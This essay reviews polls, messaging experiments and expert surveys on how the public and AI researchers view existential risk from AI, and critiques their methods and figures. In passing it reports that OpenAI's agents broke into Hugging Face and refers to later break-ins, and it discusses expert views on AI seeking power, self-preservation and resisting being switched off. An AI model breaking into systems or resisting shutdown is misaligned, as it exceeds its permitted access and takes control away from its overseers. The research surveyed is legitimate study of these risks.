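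It is easy to approve of safety standards before anybody has written them. Quinnipiac mentioned one drawback, slower development, which makes the 86 percent figure more impressive. It did not mention losing ground to China, the drawback that Trump and other opponents of regulation talk about most. Jerusalem Demsas, editor of The Argument, raises a similar doubt about her magazine's finding that voters would support a universal basic income if AI seriously damaged the economy. People who agree with the idea may be imagining anything from $15,000 to $50,000 a year.

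### Trust in the people giving the warning

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 45 percent said they had no trust in them at all, 29 percent answered "not so much," and 3 percent said they had a lot.

About half of the people in Politico's poll thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe what they are saying. Only 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing meant to make the products seem more powerful or important, a theory popular among critics of the industry.

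These findings are compatible. Someone can believe that a chief executive sincerely fears his own product and trust him less because he keeps building it. Public First conducted its poll within a week of Coxon making roughly that accusation, which may have raised the share of people who thought the warnings were sincere.

Views of the companies may also be dividing by party. The Washington Times (2026), citing the Axios Harris survey of corporate reputations, reports that Democrats and Republicans had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024 but Democrats now have "almost no favorable view" of them. This seems exaggerated, because 35 percent of Democrats in the same survey said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, not far below the 44 percent of Republicans who said so.

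### Why so few voters rank AI as a top issue

In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 percent ranked AI among their top two issues. Since 25 percent thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, only about 2 percent both expected extinction and prioritized AI. That is about 7 percent of those who expected extinction, so they were hardly more likely than other voters to rank AI as a top issue.

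Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political polling, thinks the danger will remain theoretical to people until they notice AI affecting their own lives. He compares the issue with abortion. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular in polls for years, but Republicans suffered the full political damage only after the Supreme Court ended the right. The poll offers some support for his view, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two where AI already does the most.

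Another explanation is that many of the 27 percent do not really hold the belief. Someone who has never thought about the subject may pick "likely" because the question brought up a frightening idea, then forget about it. The concern about alien invasions shows that this happens, but Annenberg has evidence that people's general views of AI are more stable. It interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. On a scale where 1 means that people ranked in the same order both times and 0 means that the two sets of answers were unrelated, answers about AI's expected effect on the country scored 0.64. Answers about how often people used AI, which they presumably knew, scored 0.66. Annenberg did not ask about extinction, so that belief could be much less stable.

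People may also expect extinction, but not soon. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 51 percent thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years, but only 18 percent thought so about the next ten. A voter who expects AI to kill everyone in the 23rd century could reasonably care more about the price of food. This can explain much of the mismatch without anyone being thoughtless or insincere. It would not apply to people who accepted Coxon's timetable, under which the danger might arrive within about four years.

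The ranking question also keeps the figure low, because a person could care a great deal about AI and still put two other issues first. And in June 2026 the parties were not offering voters a clear choice about extinction, so a voter who feared it had little reason to base their vote on it. These explanations could all be true, and The Argument's poll cannot distinguish between them. A poll could do so by asking when people expect extinction and whether they think any politician could prevent it.

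The Argument polled voters before the July break-in and the September warnings, either of which might have changed the result. Opinion can also shift without a crisis, although Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain and Demsas, worried that only a crisis would make people care enough. Between Annenberg's two interviews, four months apart, opposition to new local data centres rose from 49 to 61 percent overall and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country did not rise over that period.

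## What experiments on risk messages show

Polls record what people believe about AI but seldom what persuaded them. Someone who fears extinction may have got the idea from Geoffrey Hinton, from a film or from the pollster's question. Experiments that show different messages to randomly assigned groups can help identify what changes people's beliefs.

### Do extinction headlines make people forget about bias?

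The main test of the distraction argument is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They balanced the samples by gender and ideology, but people who sign up for paid surveys may still differ from the general public.

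Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts on a single topic, which was AI as a catastrophic threat, the harms it already does, or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

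Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. They later decided that this question might mix up how likely people thought an outcome was with how much it would matter. In the second study, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. They asked all three questions in the third study.

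People were more worried about present harms than about existential risks. In the third study, they rated existential risks well below immediate ones, both for likelihood and for AI's ability to cause them, even when they had just read about catastrophe. They gave the two kinds of risk similar scores for impact, so their greater worry about present harms seems to come from thinking them more probable, not worse. The similar scores are odd, given that one kind of risk is the end of humanity, but perhaps people put everything serious near the top of the scale.

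The table shows how catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Statistically significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
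| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Just short |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5 percent threshold, that many tests would produce three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect.

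Catastrophe headlines raised belief in AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point out of five. In the first study they also raised belief in its ability to cause present harms, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. The only result that favours the argument came from the second study, where people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. The larger third study found no such fall. Judging from its published figures, it could have missed a drop of about 0.2 points but probably not one of 0.4, so any distraction of this kind is likely to be small.

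Hoes describes the result more cautiously than the paper's title does. She says only that talking about distant dangers need not make people less alert to present ones, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

### What a survey of readers cannot test

Many critics who make the distraction argument, including those whose version Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct, worry more about institutions than about individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, makes the same distinction. It counts the Zurich result as evidence against a simple theory that individuals are distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

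A survey respondent can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a foundation with $10 million cannot give all of it to both, and a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon has to choose a subject. The public could therefore worry about both dangers while money moved from one to the other. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks, which does force a choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings. Even a ranking would show only the public's priorities, not those of the people who award research grants.

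Newspaper space is limited too, so a front-page story about catastrophe takes space that could have gone to one about bias. The experiment did not test the effect of this displacement, because the comparison group read no headlines. Testing it would require comparing people who read five stories about catastrophe with people who read, say, three about catastrophe and two about bias.

The experiment also lasted only minutes. Reading five headlines may have little effect on someone's other concerns, but three years of such headlines might weaken those concerns or, just as plausibly, make people more attentive to AI in general. Researchers can't randomly assign people to three years of news, but they could show participants stories every week for a few months. They could also study grants and parliamentary hearings directly.

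### How far do arguments move people?

A quarter of a point on a five-point scale is hard to interpret. In other studies, people estimated the probability of a catastrophe before and after encountering an argument for expecting one, and their estimates rose by an average of about one to seven percentage points. The larger increases come from studies without a control group.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to raise public awareness of such dangers, ran one of the first of these studies in 2023. Its *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants saw an article or a video, such as a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end humanity. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent, and videos had a larger effect than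 articles.

But everybody answered the same question before and after an alarming message, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to see. The group also reports that awareness rose in 40 percent of participants, meaning that they ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or named it for the first time. It counted people who moved the other way as showing no effect, so even random changes of answer would have produced some apparent rise in awareness.

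AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* shows how much random change to expect. This small, informal project asked Americans for their p(doom), showed each of them one of eleven arguments, and asked again. In the main round of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

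One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It was introduced, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, though it did less than most to raise their estimates. How people rate an argument is evidently a poor guide to how it changes their beliefs. One participant rated an argument four out of five for persuasiveness and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

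The results also depended on whether people saw counterarguments. In the first, smaller round, each argument came with a list of them, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. An article or speech that warns of extinction without mentioning objections may therefore persuade people who would have lowered their estimates after a debate. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control raised estimates more than arguments about dangerous new machine agents. The ranking is rough, with only about 45 people per argument, but it suggests that the public may find the political economists' version of the danger easier to believe.

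Johanna Roniger tested the tone of the warning for a master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one about efforts to reduce it, a mixture of the two, or no article on AI risk. The frightening version raised people's sense of danger the most. Nine percent of its readers called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause the most, although readers found it less credible than the other versions.

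All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it slightly more than the others, possibly because it left readers more confident that regulation would work, but the differences between the three were too small to be sure of. Roniger warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the articles could explain the results. Still, the experiment is evidence that warnings can change opinions about policy as well as about danger, and the control group makes it better evidence than a before-and-after survey would be.

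### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares audience members' views at the start and end of the evening. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys.

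The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people did not change their answer. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one, from the range of 40 to 60 percent to the next.

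| Earlier reading or hearing about the subject | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

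Newcomers changed their estimates most, as one would expect of people hearing the arguments for the first time. But the survey asked about previous knowledge only after the talk, and people who had just changed their minds may well have decided that they had known little beforehand, which would exaggerate the pattern. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised them. Kestin had asked whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing, and experts may have taken that point more seriously than others did, but ten people are too few to tell. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) tested AI experts more directly, randomly giving each one of four texts to read.

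The Harvard survey had no control group, such as a similar audience that heard a talk on another subject. Random changes of answer are unlikely to explain the result, since 29 people moved up and only six moved down, a much more lopsided split than AI Impacts found. Social pressure is a better explanation because, although the survey was anonymous, people had just spent an hour with a speaker who argued that they would probably die. Soares was also reporting on the effect of his own talk, and Kestin on an event he had moderated.

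The audience was far from typical. Before the talk, 93 percent already agreed with the 2023 Statement on AI Risk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards 96 percent agreed, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 percent. This shows that a talk can strengthen the views of people interested enough to attend, but it is weak evidence about people who would not have come.

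### Jobs and children ahead of extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about AI risks on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

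Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling of the four. A message performed well if people often picked it as the most compelling and seldom as the least. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating every message highly. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. The scores only compare the messages with each other, so some would have ranked last even if all 18 were persuasive.

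The method also does not measure persuasion. People who already worry about their jobs may pick a message about jobs because they agree with it, and it may not change their views. In the Zurich experiments, catastrophe headlines changed what people believed. So extinction can be the least popular theme and still shift opinion, perhaps because people have thought about it less.

Each theme had three messages, so one badly worded message could drag down the average. In the mental health theme, a line about AI as "a good therapist" did so poorly that the theme would have scored about zero without it, meaning people chose the other two messages as best and worst almost equally often. The low score for extinction is more believable because it agrees with YouGov's polling, in which extinction worried fewer people than any other harm on the list.

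Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want to mobilise the public, and they hope that safety tests, independent audits and other rules prompted by everyday harms will also protect people from catastrophe. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last in the test. But much of their paper argues for campaigning on jobs and children, the strategy the test supports. They suggest that extinction came last because people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth and cannot relate a machine takeover to their own lives. They acknowledge that no experiment has tested these explanations for AI.

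Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, measured persuasion more directly but for a different purpose. Its *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) combines experiments on more than 1,000 political videos and finds that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. The example it gives is a warning that AI will eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years, followed by promises of a guaranteed job, free healthcare premiums and income protection of up to $250,000. Viewers may have responded more to the promises than to the warning.

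*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that no serious research predicts job losses on that scale and that Blue Rose is "optimizing disinformation". That is a good reason not to broadcast the video, but a false claim can still win votes. Campaigners who warn about extinction face the same temptation to use persuasive but false claims, since these tests measure how persuasive a message is without measuring its accuracy.

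### Who gives the warning

In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious held focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants used dials to show their reactions to scripts about AI. The first script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its case for catastrophic risk. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

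For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that a danger people had treated as conjecture now seemed real. This may be because people can judge an incident for themselves, whereas they have to take an executive's warning on trust, and Quinnipiac found that most Americans do not trust such executives.

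The comparison is suggestive at best. The second script also included an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and it replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one about dehumanisation. Engagious reports no scores and used no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of dropping the executives from the effect of adding the break-in.

AI Impacts also found that, of the arguments it tested, the one from expert opinion did least to raise people's estimates of the risk. However, participants read that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", when their own estimates already averaged 24 percent, with a median of 11 percent. As one reader pointed out, some people may have lowered their estimates towards the experts' figure.

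The Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and showed voters statements about AI without saying who had made them (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*). Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment, 44 percent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man, and 38 percent agreed with Altman's hopes for scientific progress. Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation had the least agreement, with 32 percent agreeing and 31 percent disagreeing.

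None of these statements was about extinction, and the Pope's is hard to disagree with. Because nobody saw the names, the survey also cannot measure how much a name helps or hurts a message. To measure that, researchers would have to show the same warning to several random groups, crediting it to a chief executive in one, a former employee in another and a priest in a third. Such a test would help explain why people listened to Jacob Coxon.

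The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that AI safety groups were turning to popular online creators. ControlAI, a campaign group, had drawn just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million. Creators clearly reach more people, but view counts do not show whether viewers believed what they heard.

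### After the survey ends

Messages about catastrophe raised people's sense of danger in the Zurich experiments, in Roniger's, and in the surveys without control groups. Most of the changes were modest, and the researchers measured nearly all of them within minutes of the message or by the end of an evening. None of the researchers measured again a month later. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, but it did not check how long the effects it found lasted.

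There is even less evidence about action. Roniger's frightening and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say that they would read or talk about AI risk in the next six months, but she did not check whether they did. Hoes and Gilardi gave some participants a petition to sign, but their article does not discuss the result. Toscano and Stone randomly varied what people learned about a candidate and found that supporting legal liability for AI companies that harm children would help candidates of both parties, but they advise taking people's statements about changing their vote "with a grain of salt".

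People may also worry strongly about AI without treating it as a political issue. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about losing their jobs to AI but often thought it was up to them to retrain. The Argument found that many voters who thought extinction likely did not treat AI as a top issue. A message could therefore convince more people of the risk without changing what they do.

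Support for regulation may not depend on that belief. In Engagious' first round, participants backed all six proposed policies, including safety tests and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

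## What AI researchers say and whom they work with

AI Impacts runs the best-known survey of AI researchers, and the median answer in that survey matches the 5 percent that AI Impacts quoted to the public as an example of experts' estimates. A member of the University College London (UCL) team that ran a rival survey has concluded that researchers are not concerned about extinction. The surveys conflict less than that conclusion suggests, because they asked very different questions.

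### The 5 percent figure

In October 2023 AI Impacts sent a survey invitation to everyone it could reach who had published in any of six leading AI research outlets in 2022. Grace, Stewart and colleagues analyse the 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They offered respondents $50 and did not mention risk in the invitation, so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to reply.

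Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. In answer to a separate question, nearly all respondents assigned probabilities totaling 100 percent to five possible long-run outcomes of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| What people estimated | Number asked | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
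| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance of an extremely bad long-run result, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The third row gives a reason not to take the numbers literally. AI cannot be more likely to cause extinction or disempowerment through a loss of human control than to cause them by any means, yet the median for the narrower question was twice as high, as it had been in 2022. This is the conjunction fallacy, which YouGov's respondents also committed when asked about nuclear weapons.

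Other changes of wording had even larger effects. Researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, they gave the same odds for 2116, though the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they had first seen the odds of some rare events.

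AI researchers don't have an especially good record as forecasters either. A newer panel of experts, for example, greatly underestimated progress in programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel's median expert expected the best model to score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model scored 33 percent on one batch of these problems soon after the survey closed.

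The AI Impacts survey is better evidence that researchers do not regard the danger as absurd. About 58 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad result, and 70 percent wanted society to prioritize safety research more. But 68 percent thought good results more likely than bad ones, and 55 percent said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Respondents rated only one of eleven traits, taking actions to gain power, as less likely than not to exist in some AI systems by 2043. That trait is central to the usual argument for existential risk, so some who gave high estimates may have been thinking of another route to disaster.

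AI researchers did not become more worried after ChatGPT's release. The median answers to the two extinction questions that AI Impacts had also asked in 2022 did not change, and the share of researchers who gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48 to 38 percent. Pew found a sharp rise in the American public's concern about AI over much the same period.

Because 85 percent of the researchers did not reply, those who did could still be unusually worried. Self-selection can matter a great deal. When Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience a slightly altered version of the first question, the average answer before the talk was 50.5 percent, compared with the researchers' 16.2 percent. Open Philanthropy was AI Impacts' main funder for the survey, which gives suspicious readers another reason to doubt the results.

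AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that the survey had a large selection bias. The median was also 5 percent among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for the subject cannot have produced it. About 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it, which suggests that the questions about extinction did not drive sceptics away. Some bias is still possible, since some people may have recognised the organisers' names and ignored the email.

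### One greatest worry

The UCL team thought that asking researchers for probabilities treated them as prophets and hid their uncertainty. In the summer of 2024 it wrote to 99,516 people with papers in an online preprint archive and asked, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team first published its findings in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) sorts about 3,700 written answers into some 50 topics, with up to three topics per answer.

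| Topic | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety in general | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers, "Our survey suggests not". The survey cannot support so broad a conclusion, because respondents named only their single greatest worry. It measures how extinction ranks against other worries, much as YouGov's poll did by letting people pick three likely causes of extinction. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance could easily name misinformation instead, because it is already happening.

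The 3.4 percent also depends on how the team sorted the answers. For example, it put the answer that AGI is approaching "but we are not ready in terms of safety" under general safety. Adding together existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety, and disempowerment gives 12 percent, more than any single topic in the table. That total counts some people twice and includes answers that have little to do with extinction, so the true share whose chief worry was extinction lies between 3.4 and 12 percent. Even the higher figure is about half the share who worried about some kind of AI misuse, which O'Donovan and colleagues put at nearly 25 percent.

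The two teams also dispute the quality of each other's samples. AI Impacts gives the UCL survey a response rate of 4 percent, while the UCL team gives 7.6 percent. Of the 7,595 people who opened the survey, 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. Both rates are correct, but the higher one counts everyone who opened the survey and the lower one counts only the analysed responses. The lower one is closest to how AI Impacts calculated its own rate of 15 percent, and on that basis the UCL survey has a larger sample but a lower response rate.

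Researchers were much more hopeful than the public. In the UCL survey, 87 percent said AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 percent of the British public in an official survey. O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise a study by Luye Bao and two colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, 41 percent of whom saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. This combination of views explains how researchers can be optimistic about AI and still see a noticeable chance of disaster.

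Most of these data are now old for a fast-moving subject. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The best recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose experts include people from industry and policy as well as scientists. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and 10 percent if it was rapid. Many people who disagree about the danger may therefore be disagreeing about how fast AI will progress. The experts gave a 62 percent chance of a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the public gave 35 percent.

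In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, only 35 percent of AI Impacts' respondents had preferred slower progress, and 38 percent faster. Opinion may well have moved after the summer's break-ins. But AI Impacts had asked which speed would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, and small differences in wording matter on this subject.

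### Tools and agents

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey of the beliefs behind these disagreements. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 replies, about 10 percent. Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth presumably agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a risk can be overstated and still warrant concern.

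Field found that people who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own were also more likely to think that "we can always just turn off our AIs" and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. Field describes the first group as seeing AI as a controllable tool and the second as seeing it as an uncontrollable agent.

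These are clusters of statements, not necessarily of people. The same correlations would appear if experts were spread evenly between the two extremes, with most holding a mixture of both views. To find out whether there are two camps, a researcher would have to group the respondents rather than the statements and check whether few fell in the middle.

The least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety. Sixty-three percent of the sample had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, and that better communication should start with the basic concepts.

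The data fit other explanations equally well. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the worry may have come first. A person's job can also lead to both the worry and the knowledge. Field found most of the sample's safety researchers through a fellowship for people entering AI safety. Anyone in the fellowship would pick up the vocabulary, and few people would apply unless they were already worried.

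A rough calculation shows how much a few safety researchers could affect the result. About 25 of the 111 respondents knew the term "scalable oversight", and about four of those 25 (15 percent) thought AI could always be turned off. Field's percentages suggest that the sample contained only about eight safety researchers. If all eight knew the term and thought AI could not always be turned off, leaving them out would raise the share who thought it could to four of 17, or 24 percent. The gap between those who knew the term and those who did not would shrink from 26 points to 17 solely because the sample had changed.

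The correlations are also weak. The one between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in knowledge account for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. The most worried experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so Field's reasoning would equally support the claim that learning more about it would make them less worried.

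Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 9 percent among researchers who had thought a lot about the subject and 5 percent among those who had thought little about it. They acknowledge that people may think about it a lot because they are concerned. Their paper also reports that 71 percent of the first group and 34 percent of the second gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance. The 71 percent figure cannot be right, because the same paper puts both groups' median estimate for that outcome at 5 percent.

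Field included an experiment, which can separate cause from selection. Participants read one of four texts chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Reading a page also teaches people much less than studying a field does. A better test would teach the concepts to a random half of a few hundred machine-learning students and question all of them again a year later.

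### Where the arguments part

*Why They Disagree* analyzes what people say at length in 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, rather than the opinions they choose from a list in a survey. Its three authors used language models to break each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. The models labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. Two human reviewers then checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196.

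The models next compared optimists' arguments with pessimists', one pair at a time. Where two conclusions conflicted, the models looked for the premises that could not both be true, and set aside any disagreement that would disappear if the speakers settled a more basic one. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, have published estimates of doom that are about as far apart as estimates can be. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and many good AI systems to contain the damage done by a bad one. Yampolskiy thinks that systems will keep modifying themselves and that humanity gets no second chance after an existential failure. Neither thinks extinction is acceptable, and four of their other disagreements follow from the one about how fast superintelligence will emerge.

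The table gives the average for all such pairs on existential risk. The last column shows how often each kind of premise appeared in the arguments, which is roughly what one would expect if people disagreed about everything equally.

| Kind of premise | Share of basic disagreements | Share of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
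| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Values may matter more than this suggests. Speakers left over 40 percent of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two people can also agree that extinction is unacceptable but disagree about whether a 1 percent chance of it is, as LeCun and Stuart Russell seemed to by the end of their social media debate. But a separate project cited in the paper, in which opposing experts argued with each other for months, also traced the dispute mainly to forecasts and causes. The project produced little agreement, so the experts had not simply misunderstood each other.

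The podcast guests divided along much the same line as Field's respondents. The most common pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Several optimists argued, as Zador and LeCun do, that a designed machine will lack the drives of an evolved animal. Two very different methods therefore suggest that people disagree mainly about whether advanced AI will behave like something its makers designed or like something with aims of its own. Experiments on real systems can provide some evidence about that, which they could not do if the disagreement were mainly about values.

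### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller report that 83.1 percent of collaborations in AI safety and AI ethics stay within one field or the other. They used lists of keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped which researchers had written together.

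That percentage measures homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Here it is the share of links between co-authors that join two people with the same label. In a hypothetical group of six researchers, Ann, Bob and Cat work on safety, and each has written with the other two, which makes three links. Dev, Eve and Flo work on ethics, and Eve has written with both Dev and Flo, which makes two more. Cat and Dev have also written a paper together, which is the only link between the two fields. Five of the six links stay within a field, so homophily is 5/6, or 83 percent.

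A figure like this means little unless it is compared with the rate expected by chance. If three of six researchers work on safety and three do not, 6 of the 15 possible pairs are within the same group, so random collaboration would average 40 percent. If five of the six worked on safety, it would average about 67 percent.

Roytburg and Miller, who studied AI safety and AI ethics as two separate communities, labelled each paper by its keywords. A paper with only safety terms counted as pure safety, one with only ethics terms as pure ethics, and any other as mixed. They labelled each author the same way, using all of that author's papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, whose links they analysed, 27 percent were pure safety, 22 percent were pure ethics, and 51 percent were mixed, having written about both.

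Roytburg and Miller say that the 83.1 percent of collaborations are between people who focus exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but the count must have put mixed authors on one side or the other. By their definitions, a pure safety author has written only pure safety papers and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers, so the two can never have written a paper together. If the count covered only such people, homophily would be 100 percent. Their other figures also suggest that mixed authors were included, since 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics combine to exactly 83.1 percent if every author in the count is classed as either safety or ethics.

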